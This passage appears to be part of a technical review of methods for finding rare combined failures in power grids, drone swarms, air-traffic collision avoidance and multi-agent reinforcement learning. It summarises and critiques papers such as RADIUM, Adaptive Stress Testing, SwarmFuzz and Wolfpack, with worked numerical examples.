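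In the continuous model, the penalty for an outage also depends on how much of the line's admittance is lost. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 1.4 points for weakening a line from its average strength to half its admittance, and about 10.5 points for removing 95% of its admittance. The search would then favour partial failures, which are rare on real lines.

### Alternating between failures and repairs

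The sampler also looks for a dispatch that withstands the failures it finds. It does this by applying the same kind of random steps to the dispatch, but with weights that favour low severity. For the grids, Dawson and Fan's settings work as follows:

1. Draw ten dispatches at random within the allowed limits, and ten sets of line strengths from the prior.
2. Give each dispatch ten Markov steps. Its weight is e^(−average severity over the ten current contingencies), so dispatches that cope well with all ten are favoured.
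3. Give each contingency ten Markov steps, using the weight described above, to find failures that the new dispatches don't withstand.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 100 rounds. In the last ten, leave out the noise so that the solutions settle on the nearest peak.
5. Return the dispatch with the lowest average severity, along with the final ten contingencies.

The alternation matters because a repair makes the old list of failures out of date. Suppose the search finds that losing lines 1 and 2 is dangerous, and the dispatcher responds by moving power to lines 3 and 4. Losing lines 1 and 2 is now harmless, so a dispatcher who tested only that pair would conclude that the grid was safe, even though losing lines 3 and 4 may be dangerous.

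With these settings, updating the dispatches takes 10 × 10 × 10 × 100, or 100,000, power flows. The result includes only ten contingencies, all aimed at the final dispatch. Random Chemistry produced tens of thousands of failing sets for one dispatch, so it better suits a planner who wants a long list. Dawson and Fan's method is for an operator who wants a safer dispatch and some examples of what could still go wrong.

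### Tests on two small grids

Dawson and Fan tested the method on a 14-bus grid with 20 lines and a 57-bus grid with 80 lines. They compared it with a gradient-based adversarial optimiser given the same computing budget. On the 14-bus grid, the optimiser produced a dispatch that withstood all ten contingencies it had predicted. They then tested this dispatch on a million contingencies drawn at random from the prior, and 17.7% were worse than any of the ten.

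The optimiser had fitted the dispatch to ten known contingencies, and success on those same ten was then treated as evidence of safety. A quick test on ten random contingencies would probably have revealed the problem. If 17.7% of random cases are worse than predicted, a sample of ten includes at least one such case about six times out of seven.

None of the million random cases was worse than the worst contingency the sampler had predicted for its own dispatch. That contingency combined the complete loss of a line serving a generator with the partial loss of another line. The sampler took 142 seconds on the 14-bus grid and 1,438 seconds on the 57-bus grid.

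The sampler's dispatch was also safer. Dawson and Fan found that it broke a limit in 9 times fewer random cases than the optimiser's when one line was impaired, 7 times fewer when two or three were, and 11 times fewer when four were. If these ratios hold overall, it still broke a limit in about 2% of random cases. It cost more to run on average, because it kept more in reserve. A line counted as impaired if it was below 90% of its rated capacity, so a "double outage" here may be two slightly weakened lines.

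Finding a contingency worse than a million random ones does not prove that the sampler covered all the dangerous combinations, because a single extreme prediction is enough to pass that test. A search that returned only the loss of all 20 lines would probably pass too. The sampler's result is more useful than that because its worst case involved only two lines.

It is also unclear how much the second line contributed. The standard 14-bus grid has a generator connected by only one line, and the first outage appears to be that line. Losing it alone would isolate the generator, and a single-outage test would have included that outage. To show that the danger came from the combination, Dawson and Fan would need to give the severity of each outage alone and of both together.

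These grids are small enough to check by brute force. At the speed measured for *RADIUM*, simulating all 1,048,576 combinations of complete outages on the 14-bus grid would take about 21 minutes. Simulating all the pairs and triples on the 57-bus grid would take about 15 minutes. These simulations would leave out partial failures, but they would show which dangerous combinations the sampler had missed. Comparing the sampler with random cases can't reveal missed combinations that are too rare to appear in those cases.

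### How the assumed probabilities affect the results

The 17.7% is a share of simulated cases, not an estimate of how often the grid would fail, because the simulation takes out more lines than would be out on a normal day. If each line has an independent 5% chance of being out, two or more lines are out in about 26% of draws for a grid with 20 lines. With 80 lines, this rises to 91%, and four lines are out on average.

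A line that fails once a year and takes nine hours to repair is out about 0.1% of the time. If each of the 20 lines had that chance of being out, two or more would be out in only about one draw in 5,300. No line would be out in 98% of draws, so the share of cases worse than predicted could hardly exceed 2%, even for the optimiser's dispatch.

The search itself depends less on this assumption. Lowering the chance of an outage from 5% to 0.1% raises the penalty for each one from 2.9 to 6.9 points, but an extra violation of 0.07 units is still enough to offset it. The sampler would therefore often return similar combinations, but the test would give a very different impression of how common they are.

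The assumption that outages are independent is also weak, as Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues acknowledge about their own study of pairs. Suppose two lines each have a 5% chance of being out, and both are out 1% of the time because they share towers. If their outages were independent, both would be out 0.25% of the time. With the shared towers, when one line is out, adding the other lowers the combination's log-probability by 1.4 points instead of 2.9. Dawson and Fan's formula allows for such correlations, but the user has to supply them, and Dawson and Fan did not include any in their tests.

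Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues also suggest drawing the failure rates at random and repeating the analysis to see how much the ranking changes. Running the sampler with several priors would do the same here. A combination that keeps appearing across priors is a safer choice for an upgrade than one that appears only with a particular outage rate.

Dawson and Fan sample outages for one set of operating conditions. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) instead tests every contingency on a list and samples the states of the grid. It gives more simulations to contingencies whose risk is still uncertain. This helps because a contingency that is dangerous in 2% of grid states has a 36% chance of looking harmless in all of the first 50 states sampled. But the list must be short enough to test in full, which rules out most larger combinations.

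### A broken limit is not a blackout

MIT News described the grid results more dramatically than the papers support. Its article *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission* reported that conventional methods identified a single line as the most vulnerable, while the new algorithm found that if a second line also failed, "a complete blackout could occur".

The simulator used for this result can't show a complete blackout. It is a steady-state model without cascades, so it doesn't simulate relays tripping, generators disconnecting or customers losing supply. The simulated grid also can't split into islands, because the formula for admittance never quite reaches zero, and a line that would be gone in a real grid remains as a very weak connection.

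A combination of failures with a high severity score could therefore start a blackout, or it could cause a voltage problem that operators could correct. Dawson and Fan's project page uses more cautious wording, describing line outages "that could lead to a blackout". Someone would have to simulate the cascade to find out which would happen.

Because it leaves out line flow limits, the sampler would also miss some of the combinations described earlier. When the town that draws 300 MW through three lines loses two of them, the last line is 36% over its limit. If the voltage stayed within bounds, the sampler would give this pair of failures no penalty. Adding a penalty for overloads would be simple, but the published grid results don't include one.

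### How RADIUM changed the target

In the original method, more damage always raises the weight. *RADIUM* instead sets a threshold for failure, and severity above the threshold adds very little. The score that it adds to the logarithm of the prior is

- severity − threshold, if the severity is below the threshold
- 1 − e^(threshold − severity), if it is above

Above the threshold, the score cannot exceed 1. In the simplified 5% case, an extra outage subtracts 2.94 points, so adding one to a combination that already causes failure is never worthwhile.

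Suppose the threshold is 4, the value used for the 14-bus grid. If losing line A alone gives a severity of 5, its score is 0.63. Adding line B might raise the severity to 50, but the score would rise only to 1, and that gain of 0.37 is too small to offset the penalty for a second failure. The original method would have added B because it raises the severity by 45. If losing A alone gives a severity of 1 and losing both gives 5, the score rises from −3 to 0.63, and this gain of 3.63 is large enough for *RADIUM* to add B.

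The new target therefore favours failures with no unnecessary outages, much like the minimal failing sets that Random Chemistry finds. This suits a planner who wants to know the most likely ways the grid could fail. It is less suitable for estimating risk, because a small blackout just above the threshold scores almost as high as a national one.

*RADIUM* also makes tempering a standard part of the method. The factor that multiplies severity reaches 39% after a tenth of the rounds and 92% halfway through, so the search begins with likely failures and moves on to rarer, more severe ones. The original algorithm, as printed, scored each contingency using the dispatch that performed best under it, so a contingency that made nine out of ten dispatches fail could look harmless. *RADIUM* instead averages the score over all the dispatches.

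Dawson and colleagues give a formula for the distribution of repaired designs, which implies that repair is more likely to produce designs that fail less often. The proof appears to have a gap. It uses a theorem that applies only if one joint distribution of designs and failures is consistent with both sampling steps, and generally no such distribution exists. In a joint distribution, if contingency 1 is especially common with dispatch A, then dispatch A must be especially common with contingency 1. But the failure step makes contingency 1 more likely with dispatch A because dispatch A fails under it, and the repair step makes dispatch A less likely with contingency 1 for the same reason.

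The experiments support the conclusion. On the problems without cameras, including the same two grids, designs from the slope-based version of *RADIUM* had lower failure rates and costs than those from the other methods. Each test used 1,000 random cases, far fewer than the million in the earlier grid paper. A design that passes all 1,000 could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%.

Dawson and colleagues also tested whether the results carry over from simulation to hardware, using a small model race car that steers with a depth camera. The original controller failed in 4.4% of simulated runs and 5 of 20 real ones, and the repaired controller failed in 0.6% and 1 of 20. The repair probably helped, but if both controllers were equally good, chance would produce an improvement at least this large in the real runs about 9% of the time. The real failure rates were also well above the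 simulated ones. The grid work has had no comparison between simulation and hardware.

### Learning from a few observed failures

All these searches need a simulator that can produce as many failures as the user wants. After a real blackout, an investigator instead has plenty of data from normal days, only a few minutes or days of data from the failure, and no complete model of what happened. *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called CalNF.

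CalNF tries to infer hidden conditions, such as delays that nobody recorded, from what people could observe. It uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns simple random noise into samples from a more complicated distribution. Training such a network on a handful of failures alone would make it memorise their accidental details. CalNF reduces this risk in three steps:

1. Draw several random samples from the few failure records, with repeats allowed.
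2. Train one network on all of these samples and on the normal data, with a different label for each sample and a zero label for normal conditions. A penalty keeps the distributions for the failure samples similar to one another.
3. Search for the mixture of labels that best explains all the failure records together.

The network can then generate more examples of the hidden conditions that might have produced the failure. CalNF explained new failure data better than the alternatives on three of four test problems, and about as well as the best of them on the fourth. In one test, it learned from a single failed drone flight.

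The main application was Southwest Airlines' scheduling crisis in December 2022, when the airline cancelled more than 16,000 flights. For the four busiest airports, Dawson and colleagues had to infer 24 hidden quantities from training data covering 9 normal days and 4 disrupted days. In a larger model with ten airports, CalNF estimated that Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix ran increasingly short of aircraft. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but almost half of the planes bound for them came through Denver or Chicago Midway, which did. The airline's aircraft positions are not public, so nobody outside the company can check this inference directly.

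The same approach could help investigate a blackout like the one in Spain and Portugal, where investigators lacked data on small solar installations and many protection settings. It would suggest which hidden conditions best explain the recorded voltages. It would not list other combinations that could cause a blackout, and Dawson and colleagues state that it does not estimate the risk of failure. It also assumes that failures have something in common with normal operation, which may not hold once a grid has started to break apart.

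### Larger grids

The largest grid in Dawson and Fan's two papers and *RADIUM* has 57 buses. Going from 14 to 57 buses made the sampler about ten times slower. If the time kept growing at the same rate, a run on the 2,383-bus Polish model would take about eight days. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two points and assumes that 100 rounds would still be enough with 2,896 branches instead of 80. Dawson and Fan planned to move from Python to C++, a faster language, for networks of practical size.

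*Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* tests a diffusion model on a 118-bus grid. Like Dawson and Fan's sampler, the model combines random noise with a push towards higher severity, but it has no accept-or-reject step to correct errors in its neural network's predictions. It also scores severity differently, so its results don't show how well the sampler would work on a grid that size.

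The same group may publish more grid results. MIT's *Learning how to predict rare kinds of failures* (2025) reports that Dawson was applying the methods behind CalNF to failures in power networks.

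## Searching for combined disturbances in robot teams and air traffic

In a power grid, a list of failed components describes most combinations well enough. But drones in a team or aircraft in a group move and react to one another, so a failure is a sequence of events, and the combination includes when each event happens.

Suppose that during a 30-second flight, a radio link drops out and a gust pushes one drone out of range of a neighbour, each for three seconds. The team stays in contact through either event alone and splits only if the two overlap. If both happen at random times, they overlap about one time in five, so a single test that includes both would probably miss the failure.

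The lost link is a component fault, like a line outage. The gust is a disturbance, a change in conditions that can cause trouble even when every component works as designed. Sensor noise and the moves of other aircraft are also disturbances. Disturbances can change at every moment, so the number of combinations is enormous. If two pilots can each climb, descend or stay level in every one of 50 seconds, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible sequences.

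### Keeping a drone team connected

Dawson and Fan tested their sampler on teams of 5 and 10 drones that fly to a goal in uncertain wind. The search for failures changes the wind and the strength of the radio link between each pair of drones, and the search for repairs changes the planned flight paths. Each flight lasts 30 simulated seconds.

Three drones are enough to show how to calculate the connectivity measure from the first section, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. Suppose A and B are in contact, and so are B and C, but A and C are not. If both links have a strength of 1, the Laplacian is

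| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Each number on the diagonal is the total strength of that drone's links, and every other number is minus the strength of the link between two drones. An eigenvalue is a number by which the table multiplies some list of values. This table multiplies (1, 1, 1) by 0, (1, 0, −1) by 1, and (1, −2, 1) by 3, so its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The second-smallest is 1. It would be 3 if A and C were also in contact, and 0 if C had no contact with A or B.

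Distance weakens a link as well. Dawson and Fan multiply its strength by

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20 × (range² − distance²)))

With a range of 1, this factor is 0.98 at a distance of 0.9 but 0.015 at 1.1. The table shows what happens if all three drones start in full contact, the link between A and C fails, and a gust moves C to a distance of 1.1 from B. The connectivity cost is again 1 ÷ (eigenvalue + 0.01).

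| What goes wrong | Second-smallest eigenvalue | Connectivity cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.33 |
| The link fails | 1 | 0.99 |
| The gust blows | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.02 | 31 |

The total cost of a flight is the highest connectivity cost at any moment, plus ten times the distance by which the team's centre misses the goal. A split that lasts a twentieth of a second therefore counts as much as one that lasts ten seconds. In the later *RADIUM* paper, Dawson and colleagues set the failure threshold for these flights at 10. If the cost function is the same, a flight in which the team stays fully connected but its centre ends one unit from the goal would also count as a failure, so the failure rate would include flights with no lost contact.

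Two of the methods that Dawson and Fan compared, domain randomisation and adversarial gradient descent, appeared to repair every failure but did not. Domain randomisation chooses flight paths that do well on average in random conditions, and adversarial gradient descent is the slope-following method described earlier for grids. Each method's final paths withstood all five failures that it had predicted, but a test on 100,000 random sets of conditions revealed a long tail of others. The sampler predicted the worst outcomes accurately, and its flight paths also performed much better.

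Larger teams need much more computing. With Dawson and Fan's settings, updating the flight paths requires 6,250 simulated flights. Running these one after another would take about 6 minutes for 5 drones and 74 minutes for 10, at the speeds Dawson and colleagues measured.

### Seekers and hiders

In a second test, a team of seeker robots searches an area for hiders, with either 6 seekers and 10 hiders or 12 seekers and 20 hiders. A seeker detects any hider within its sensing range. The disturbances are the hiders' paths, and a repair is a new set of paths for the seekers. Timing matters because a hider can cross a place undetected just after a seeker has left it.

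Dawson and Fan treat every hider path inside the area as equally likely, so the sampler favours paths based only on how well the hider escapes. Adversarial gradient descent also found useful failures in this test, but domain randomisation did not. The sampler produced a slightly better search pattern than gradient descent, but no better than domain randomisation.

A run can count as a success even if a hider escapes, because the cost function adds up the values for each hider. Each value is the hider's closest distance to any seeker during the run, minus the sensing range. Suppose three seekers with a range of 0.25 metres look for five hiders. Four hiders come within 0.05 metres of a seeker, which gives −0.20 each, and the fifth never comes closer than 0.55 metres, which gives +0.30. The total is −0.50, below the threshold of −0.1 in *RADIUM*, so this run would count as a success. Using the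 highest single value instead of the sum would prevent this.

Dawson and Fan also ran the test on the Robotarium, a set of small real robots that researchers can control remotely. They used 3 seekers and 5 hiders because more robots were difficult to fit into the space. When they kept the search pattern fixed and optimised the hiders' paths, the hiders easily escaped. They then optimised the search pattern as well, which took 41 seconds of computing, and the hiders could no longer escape.

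The trial shows that both the predicted failure and the repair can carry over to real robots. It gives no failure rate, and it was an easy case for the simulator, which already included the robots' speed limit. Both sides followed paths planned in advance, so no robot changed its route in response to another. Dawson and colleagues note that their simulators can't predict failures from causes they leave out, such as loose cables or lost data packets. Lost packets could matter for a team that has to stay in contact.

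### Training a generator on failed runs

The diffusion model described earlier generates sets of outages for a grid. A similar model could generate wind fields and link strengths for a drone team, but it would need many failed flights to learn from. Dawson and colleagues note that it is similarly difficult to include enough failures in the training data for learned models that stand in for a simulator.

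Suppose one random flight in 1,000 fails and the model needs 10,000 failed flights for training. Collecting them would take 10 million simulations, or about 73 days for ten drones if the flights ran one after another. A sampler could find failures faster, but the model would then learn only the kinds of failure the sampler had found. *RADIUM* needs no training data because it uses the simulator to direct its search.

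### Adaptive stress testing

The drones and seekers above follow paths fixed before the run, but an aircraft collision avoidance system reacts throughout an encounter. A disturbance in the tenth second can therefore change what the system does in the twentieth. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for failures of such a system one second at a time.

They tested prototypes of ACAS X, which was then under development to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

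The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the pilots. It receives:

- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability at each step before the end
- a fixed bonus if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision
- minus the closest distance between the aircraft if it ends without one

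The distance penalty guides the program before it has found any failure, since a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 2,000. Once it has found a failure, it can raise its reward only by finding a more likely one. If one collision needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the logarithm of that probability lowers the reward by 6.9 points. If another needs two manoeuvres with probabilities of 1 in 20 each, they lower it by 6.0 points in total, so the combination scores higher. At 1 in 100 each, they would lower it by 9.2 points, and the single manoeuvre would score higher.

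The ACAS X software did not reveal its internal state, so Lee and colleagues control the simulator only through its random seeds. A seed is a number that determines all the random draws in a step. The program can return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. It builds a tree of seed sequences as follows:

1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow seeds that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried.
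2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Continue with random seeds until the encounter ends.
4. Use the total reward to update the score of every seed along the path, and start again.

The score that decides which seed to follow is

average reward + c × √(ln(visits to this point) ÷ tries of this seed)

Lee and colleagues set c to 100. Suppose the program has visited a point 100 times. One seed has averaged a reward of −300 over 50 tries, and another −350 over 5. Their scores are about −270 and −254, so the program next tries the second seed, whose low average may be bad luck.

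### Near mid-air collisions with two and three aircraft

The program found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Lee and colleagues started from situations that were likely to become dangerous, so these are not accident rates. The difference between the two counts also doesn't measure how much danger a third aircraft adds, because the two-aircraft encounters began from positions typical of radar records, while the three-aircraft encounters began with all the aircraft heading for the same point.

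Few of the failures had a single cause. In one two-aircraft encounter, the pilots turned towards each other, one of them changed vertical speed twice, and the aircraft crossed in altitude at a bad moment. The simulated pilots take five seconds to respond to the first instruction. If aircraft 1 is 100 feet above aircraft 2 and sinking towards it at 30 feet a second when the system tells its pilot to climb, it will be 50 feet below aircraft 2 by the time the pilot responds. Climbing then brings the two closer together. The system can reverse the instruction, but the pilot needs another three seconds to respond. If the pilot had responded to the first instruction within two seconds, aircraft 1 would still have been at least 40 feet above aircraft 2.

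With three aircraft, the search found a failure that tests with two aircraft could not show. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In rare cases, all three receive conflicting messages, which could happen if A has to pass above B, B above C, and C above A. Any one pair could carry out its plan, but all three plans cannot be carried out together. The system then told all three aircraft to keep the same vertical speed, and they flew towards each other without separating in altitude. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

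Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS failed. In some of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast. ACAS X gives its instructions later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms, and that sometimes leaves too little time. The designers therefore had to weigh these rare encounters against more frequent false alarms.

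Given the same computing time, random simulation found no near mid-air collisions, while the learning program found more the longer it ran. But the search varied only the pilots' own manoeuvres, because the simulated sensors had no noise and every pilot eventually obeyed every instruction. The simulator also left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, so it made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft look more likely than they are.

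When the program found no failure, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no failure was possible or the search had missed one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that stress testing in general cannot guarantee that no failure exists, because it doesn't try every scenario. The survey also reports that researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models.

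### Fuzzing drone swarms

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the program's code and alters them further. Code coverage is a poor guide for testing a drone swarm, because the control software may run the same code whether the drones are safe or about to collide. Researchers have therefore replaced it with measures of how the swarm behaves.

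In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues look for logical flaws in swarm algorithms, meaning errors in the rules drones use to decide where to fly. *Toward Robust Swarm Algorithms via Precise Causal Analysis*, a thesis from the same university, describes the degree of causal contribution, a measure that can guide such a search. It uses counterfactual causality, which compares what happened with what would have happened without some factor. If a drone moves 2 metres to the left near an obstacle, but would have moved only half a metre without the obstacle, then the obstacle accounts for 1.5 metres of the movement. A test in which a neighbouring drone suddenly becomes the main influence on another drone's movement could be worth altering further, even if nothing has crashed yet.

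*LiTelFuzz* (2024) instead measures how close the swarm comes to breaking a rule about its whole flight, and adds one or more hostile drones to disrupt the mission. For example, if drones must always stay at least 2 metres apart and their closest approach is 3 metres, the margin is 1 metre. A test that reduces the margin to half a metre is a better starting point for the next test, even if it runs no new code and doesn't break the rule.

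### One drone's false position and another's crash

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, search for cases where a false position for one drone makes a different drone crash. GPS spoofing means sending a drone false satellite signals so that it miscalculates where it is. They shift one drone's GPS reading by 5 or 10 metres, which many defences ignore because ordinary GPS errors can be as large.

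The crash happens because a swarm algorithm sets each drone's velocity by adding three velocities together: one towards the destination, one away from obstacles and other drones, and one towards distant members of the team. Suppose a drone is about to pass an obstacle. Avoidance pushes it left at 2 metres a second, and the team pulls it right at 1 metre a second, so it passes safely on the left. If the spoofed drone drifts away to the right, the pull could grow to 2 metres a second. The two velocities then cancel, and the drone flies straight into the obstacle. A pull of 3 metres a second would take it safely past on the right.

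One of the two tools that Yao and colleagues built, SwarmFuzzBinary, makes use of this change of side:

1. Choose a pair of drones, one to spoof and one that might crash.
2. Simulate the mission without spoofing and again with spoofing throughout.
3. If the second drone passes the obstacle on the same side both times, go on to another pair or spoofing direction.
4. If it changes sides, try half the spoofing time, and keep halving the interval in which the change of side must lie until the drone hits the obstacle.

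For example, in a 120-second mission, the drone might pass the obstacle on the left without spoofing, pass it on the right with 120, 60, 30 or 15 seconds of spoofing, and hit it with 7.5 seconds. After the missions with 0 and 120 seconds of spoofing, the search needs only four more.

The other tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, uses a single simulation to estimate which drones influence each other most. It then uses a gradient-based search to find when the spoofing should start and how long it should last. Yao and colleagues tested both tools on two well-known swarm algorithms, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber, running 100 simulated missions for each setting. The table shows the share of missions in which each tool found a way to cause a failure.

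| Algorithm and false shift | Tool | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5 m | SwarmFuzzGraph | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Vicsek, 5 m | SwarmFuzzBinary | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, 10 m | SwarmFuzzGraph | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Vicsek, 10 m | SwarmFuzzBinary | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 5 m | SwarmFuzzBinary | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 10 m | SwarmFuzzBinary | 75% | 99% | 100% |

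Olfati-Saber was the easier algorithm to disrupt, but SwarmFuzzGraph found nothing in it, so anyone who used only that tool might have concluded that it was the safer one. Yao and colleagues attribute the miss to the tool's estimate of influence, which did not fit this kind of swarm, and to its slope-following search, which can overshoot the right setting.

The two algorithms also failed differently. Vicsek's drones hit the obstacle because the algorithm puts formation ahead of avoiding obstacles, while Olfati-Saber puts avoidance first and its drones hit each other. In one case, the false position pulled a drone towards an obstacle, where it stopped because its neighbours blocked the way out, and another drone flew into it. That failure needed an obstacle and three drones, none of which had a mechanical fault. The spoofing needed averaged 8 seconds for Vicsek and 1.15 seconds for Olfati-Saber.

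The results for larger swarms partly reflect the number of possible pairs of one drone to spoof and one to crash, which rises from 20 with 5 drones to 210 with 15. If every pair had the same independent chance of being vulnerable, a success rate of 28% with 5 drones would rise to about 97% with 15. The actual rate for Vicsek was 83%. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to crowding, but the extra pairs alone could explain it.

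A test with 5 drones and a 10-metre shift shows that both the pair and the timing matter. SwarmFuzzGraph, which chooses both well, succeeded in 49% of missions. Choosing only the pair well succeeded in 12%, choosing only the timing well in 5%, and choosing both at random in 8%.

SwarmFuzzBinary can still miss failures. It always starts the spoofing at the beginning of the mission, so it doesn't test a short attack that begins just before the drones reach the obstacle. It also skips a pair if the drone passes on the same side with no spoofing and with spoofing of the maximum length, although some length in between might cause a crash. It spoofs only one drone at a time, so it can't find failures that require spoofing two.

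## Finding which agents fail together in learned control

A tester looking for failures that require two faulty drones has to know which two to choose. This is hard when the drones learned their behaviour, because nobody wrote down which of them depend on each other. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together to earn a shared reward. Each agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action from what it can observe.

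The subset problem is to find the k agents in a team of n that would reduce the reward most if they failed or acted badly. It resembles the contest between an attacker and a grid operator, except that the remaining agents keep following their learned policies instead of finding the best response. In a team of 144 agents, a tester could simulate all 10,296 pairs, but not the roughly 4 × 10²² sets of 18. Finding the worst behaviour of a single set can take a whole training run.

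### Two agents that back each other up

Suppose four drones, A to D, search an area. A and B relay messages, and either can handle all the traffic alone. C and D carry cameras. With all four working, the team searches 100% of the area. Each cell in the table shows the percentage it searches after the drones in that row and column fail. Where the row and column are for the same drone, only that drone has failed.

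| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 75 | 70 |
| B | 10 | 95 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 80 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 55 | 75 |

The worst pair to lose is A and B, which leaves 10%, even though they are the two least important drones individually. A tester who ranks drones one at a time would choose C and D, the two most important, and report a worst case of 55%.

Choosing the second drone after seeing the effect of the first would still miss the pair A and B. The search would start with D, find that C is the most damaging partner, and stop at 55%. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) selects hostile cars in a driving simulation this way, first a main attacker and then a partner, because a partner that is weak alone can be critical in combination. This works if at least one member of the pair looks dangerous by itself, but neither A nor B does.

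### Searching large teams

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the subset problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their method avoids training a new attacker for each candidate set:

1. Record runs in which the whole team works normally.
2. Use these runs to train a network that estimates the reward each agent can expect, given how far that agent is compromised (ε, from 0 to 1) and the average level of compromise across the team (ξ). The training subtracts a penalty proportional to ε + ξ + εξ, so the estimate falls as either kind of compromise grows.
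3. Add agents to the set one at a time. The greedy version always adds the agent that lowers the team's average estimate most. The other version uses reinforcement learning to plan the whole sequence of choices.
4. Train the selected agents to do as much damage as they can, and measure the team's reward.

They tested this on a battle game with teams of 64 and 144, a taxi game with 50 and 100 taxis, and the Vicsek swarm algorithm with 100 and 400 agents. They compared it with random selection, with choosing the agents that can see the most others, and with three learning or evolutionary methods. One of their two versions did the most damage in 17 of 18 tests. The table shows the team's reward in four of these tests. A lower reward means the chosen set of agents was more damaging.

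| Test | Random choice | Best other method | Greedy version | Reinforcement learning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, 8 of 64 agents | 298 | 295 | 288 | 282 |
| Battle, 18 of 144 | 731 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
| Taxi, 36 of 50 | 617 | 517 | 464 | 366 |
| Taxi, 16 of 100 | 172 | 141 | 154 | 187 |

The improvement is clear in the second and third rows. In the first row it is small compared with the variation between runs (the standard deviation for random choice was 77). The last row is the only test in which another method did better.

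However, the method is poorly suited to finding backup pairs, because its estimate for an agent depends on how many teammates are compromised but not on which ones. If every selected agent is fully compromised, as in the main experiments, the estimated damage from a set of k agents is a fixed amount plus one number for each agent in the set. The worst set is then the k agents with the highest numbers, so the method still ranks individual agents, although the ranking can change with k. Li and colleagues claim that splitting the problem this way preserves the true worst set, but that can hold only if agents affect each other through the team's average behaviour, which isn't true of A and B.

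In these games, an agent's position may matter more than whether other agents can back it up. The highest-scoring agents were nearest the enemy in the battle game and near the centre, where most passengers are, in the taxi game. The estimated damage correlated closely with the damage from trained attackers (0.97 and 0.91). The team's policy stayed fixed throughout, so the experiments do not show whether training against the selected agents would have made the team safer.

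### Striking the agents that respond

The Wolfpack attack uses the team's own reaction to choose its targets. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on six maps of the StarCraft II Multi-Agent Challenge, a battle game in which each agent controls one unit. The attack works as follows:

1. Predict the next 20 steps of the game and favour a starting moment when an attack would lower the team's expected reward most.
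2. Pick one agent at random and force it to take the worst available action for the team.
3. Estimate which teammates would change their choice of action most to compensate.
4. Force those teammates to take their worst actions for the next three steps.

For example, if the first agent walks into enemy fire, a medic may move to heal it and another soldier may move to shield it. The attack then disrupts both of them. Like the loss of both relays, this removes a component and its backup, but the search finds the backup by looking at which agents respond.

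Lee, Hwang and colleagues also trained teams against the attack, a method they call WALL. The table shows the percentage of games won, averaged over the six maps. The "varied single-agent attacks" come from a collection of trained attackers that each target one agent at a time.

| Team trained against | No attack | Random attacks | Varied single-agent attacks | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
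| Random attacks | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Varied single-agent attacks | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Wolfpack may do more damage partly because it interferes more. With three responding agents, one attack overrides 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 actions, while an attack on a single agent for the same four steps overrides four. Lee, Hwang and colleagues made a fairer comparison on two maps by keeping the number of follow-up agents the same but choosing those nearest to the first agent. These attacks did less damage than Wolfpack, so the choice of agents matters too.

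Training against Wolfpack also helped against other attacks. WALL teams won 93.6% of games against the varied single-agent attacks, compared with 87.5% for teams trained on attacks of that kind. The attackers in the tests came from separate training runs, so the teams had not faced them before. But each team played on the map it had trained on, and every attack forced bad actions for only a few steps. The results therefore do not show how these teams would cope with a new map or the permanent loss of two agents.

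Training attacks can be too severe. On the map with eight soldiers, training worked best with three follow-up agents. With four, the attack disrupted so much of the team that the team learned less.

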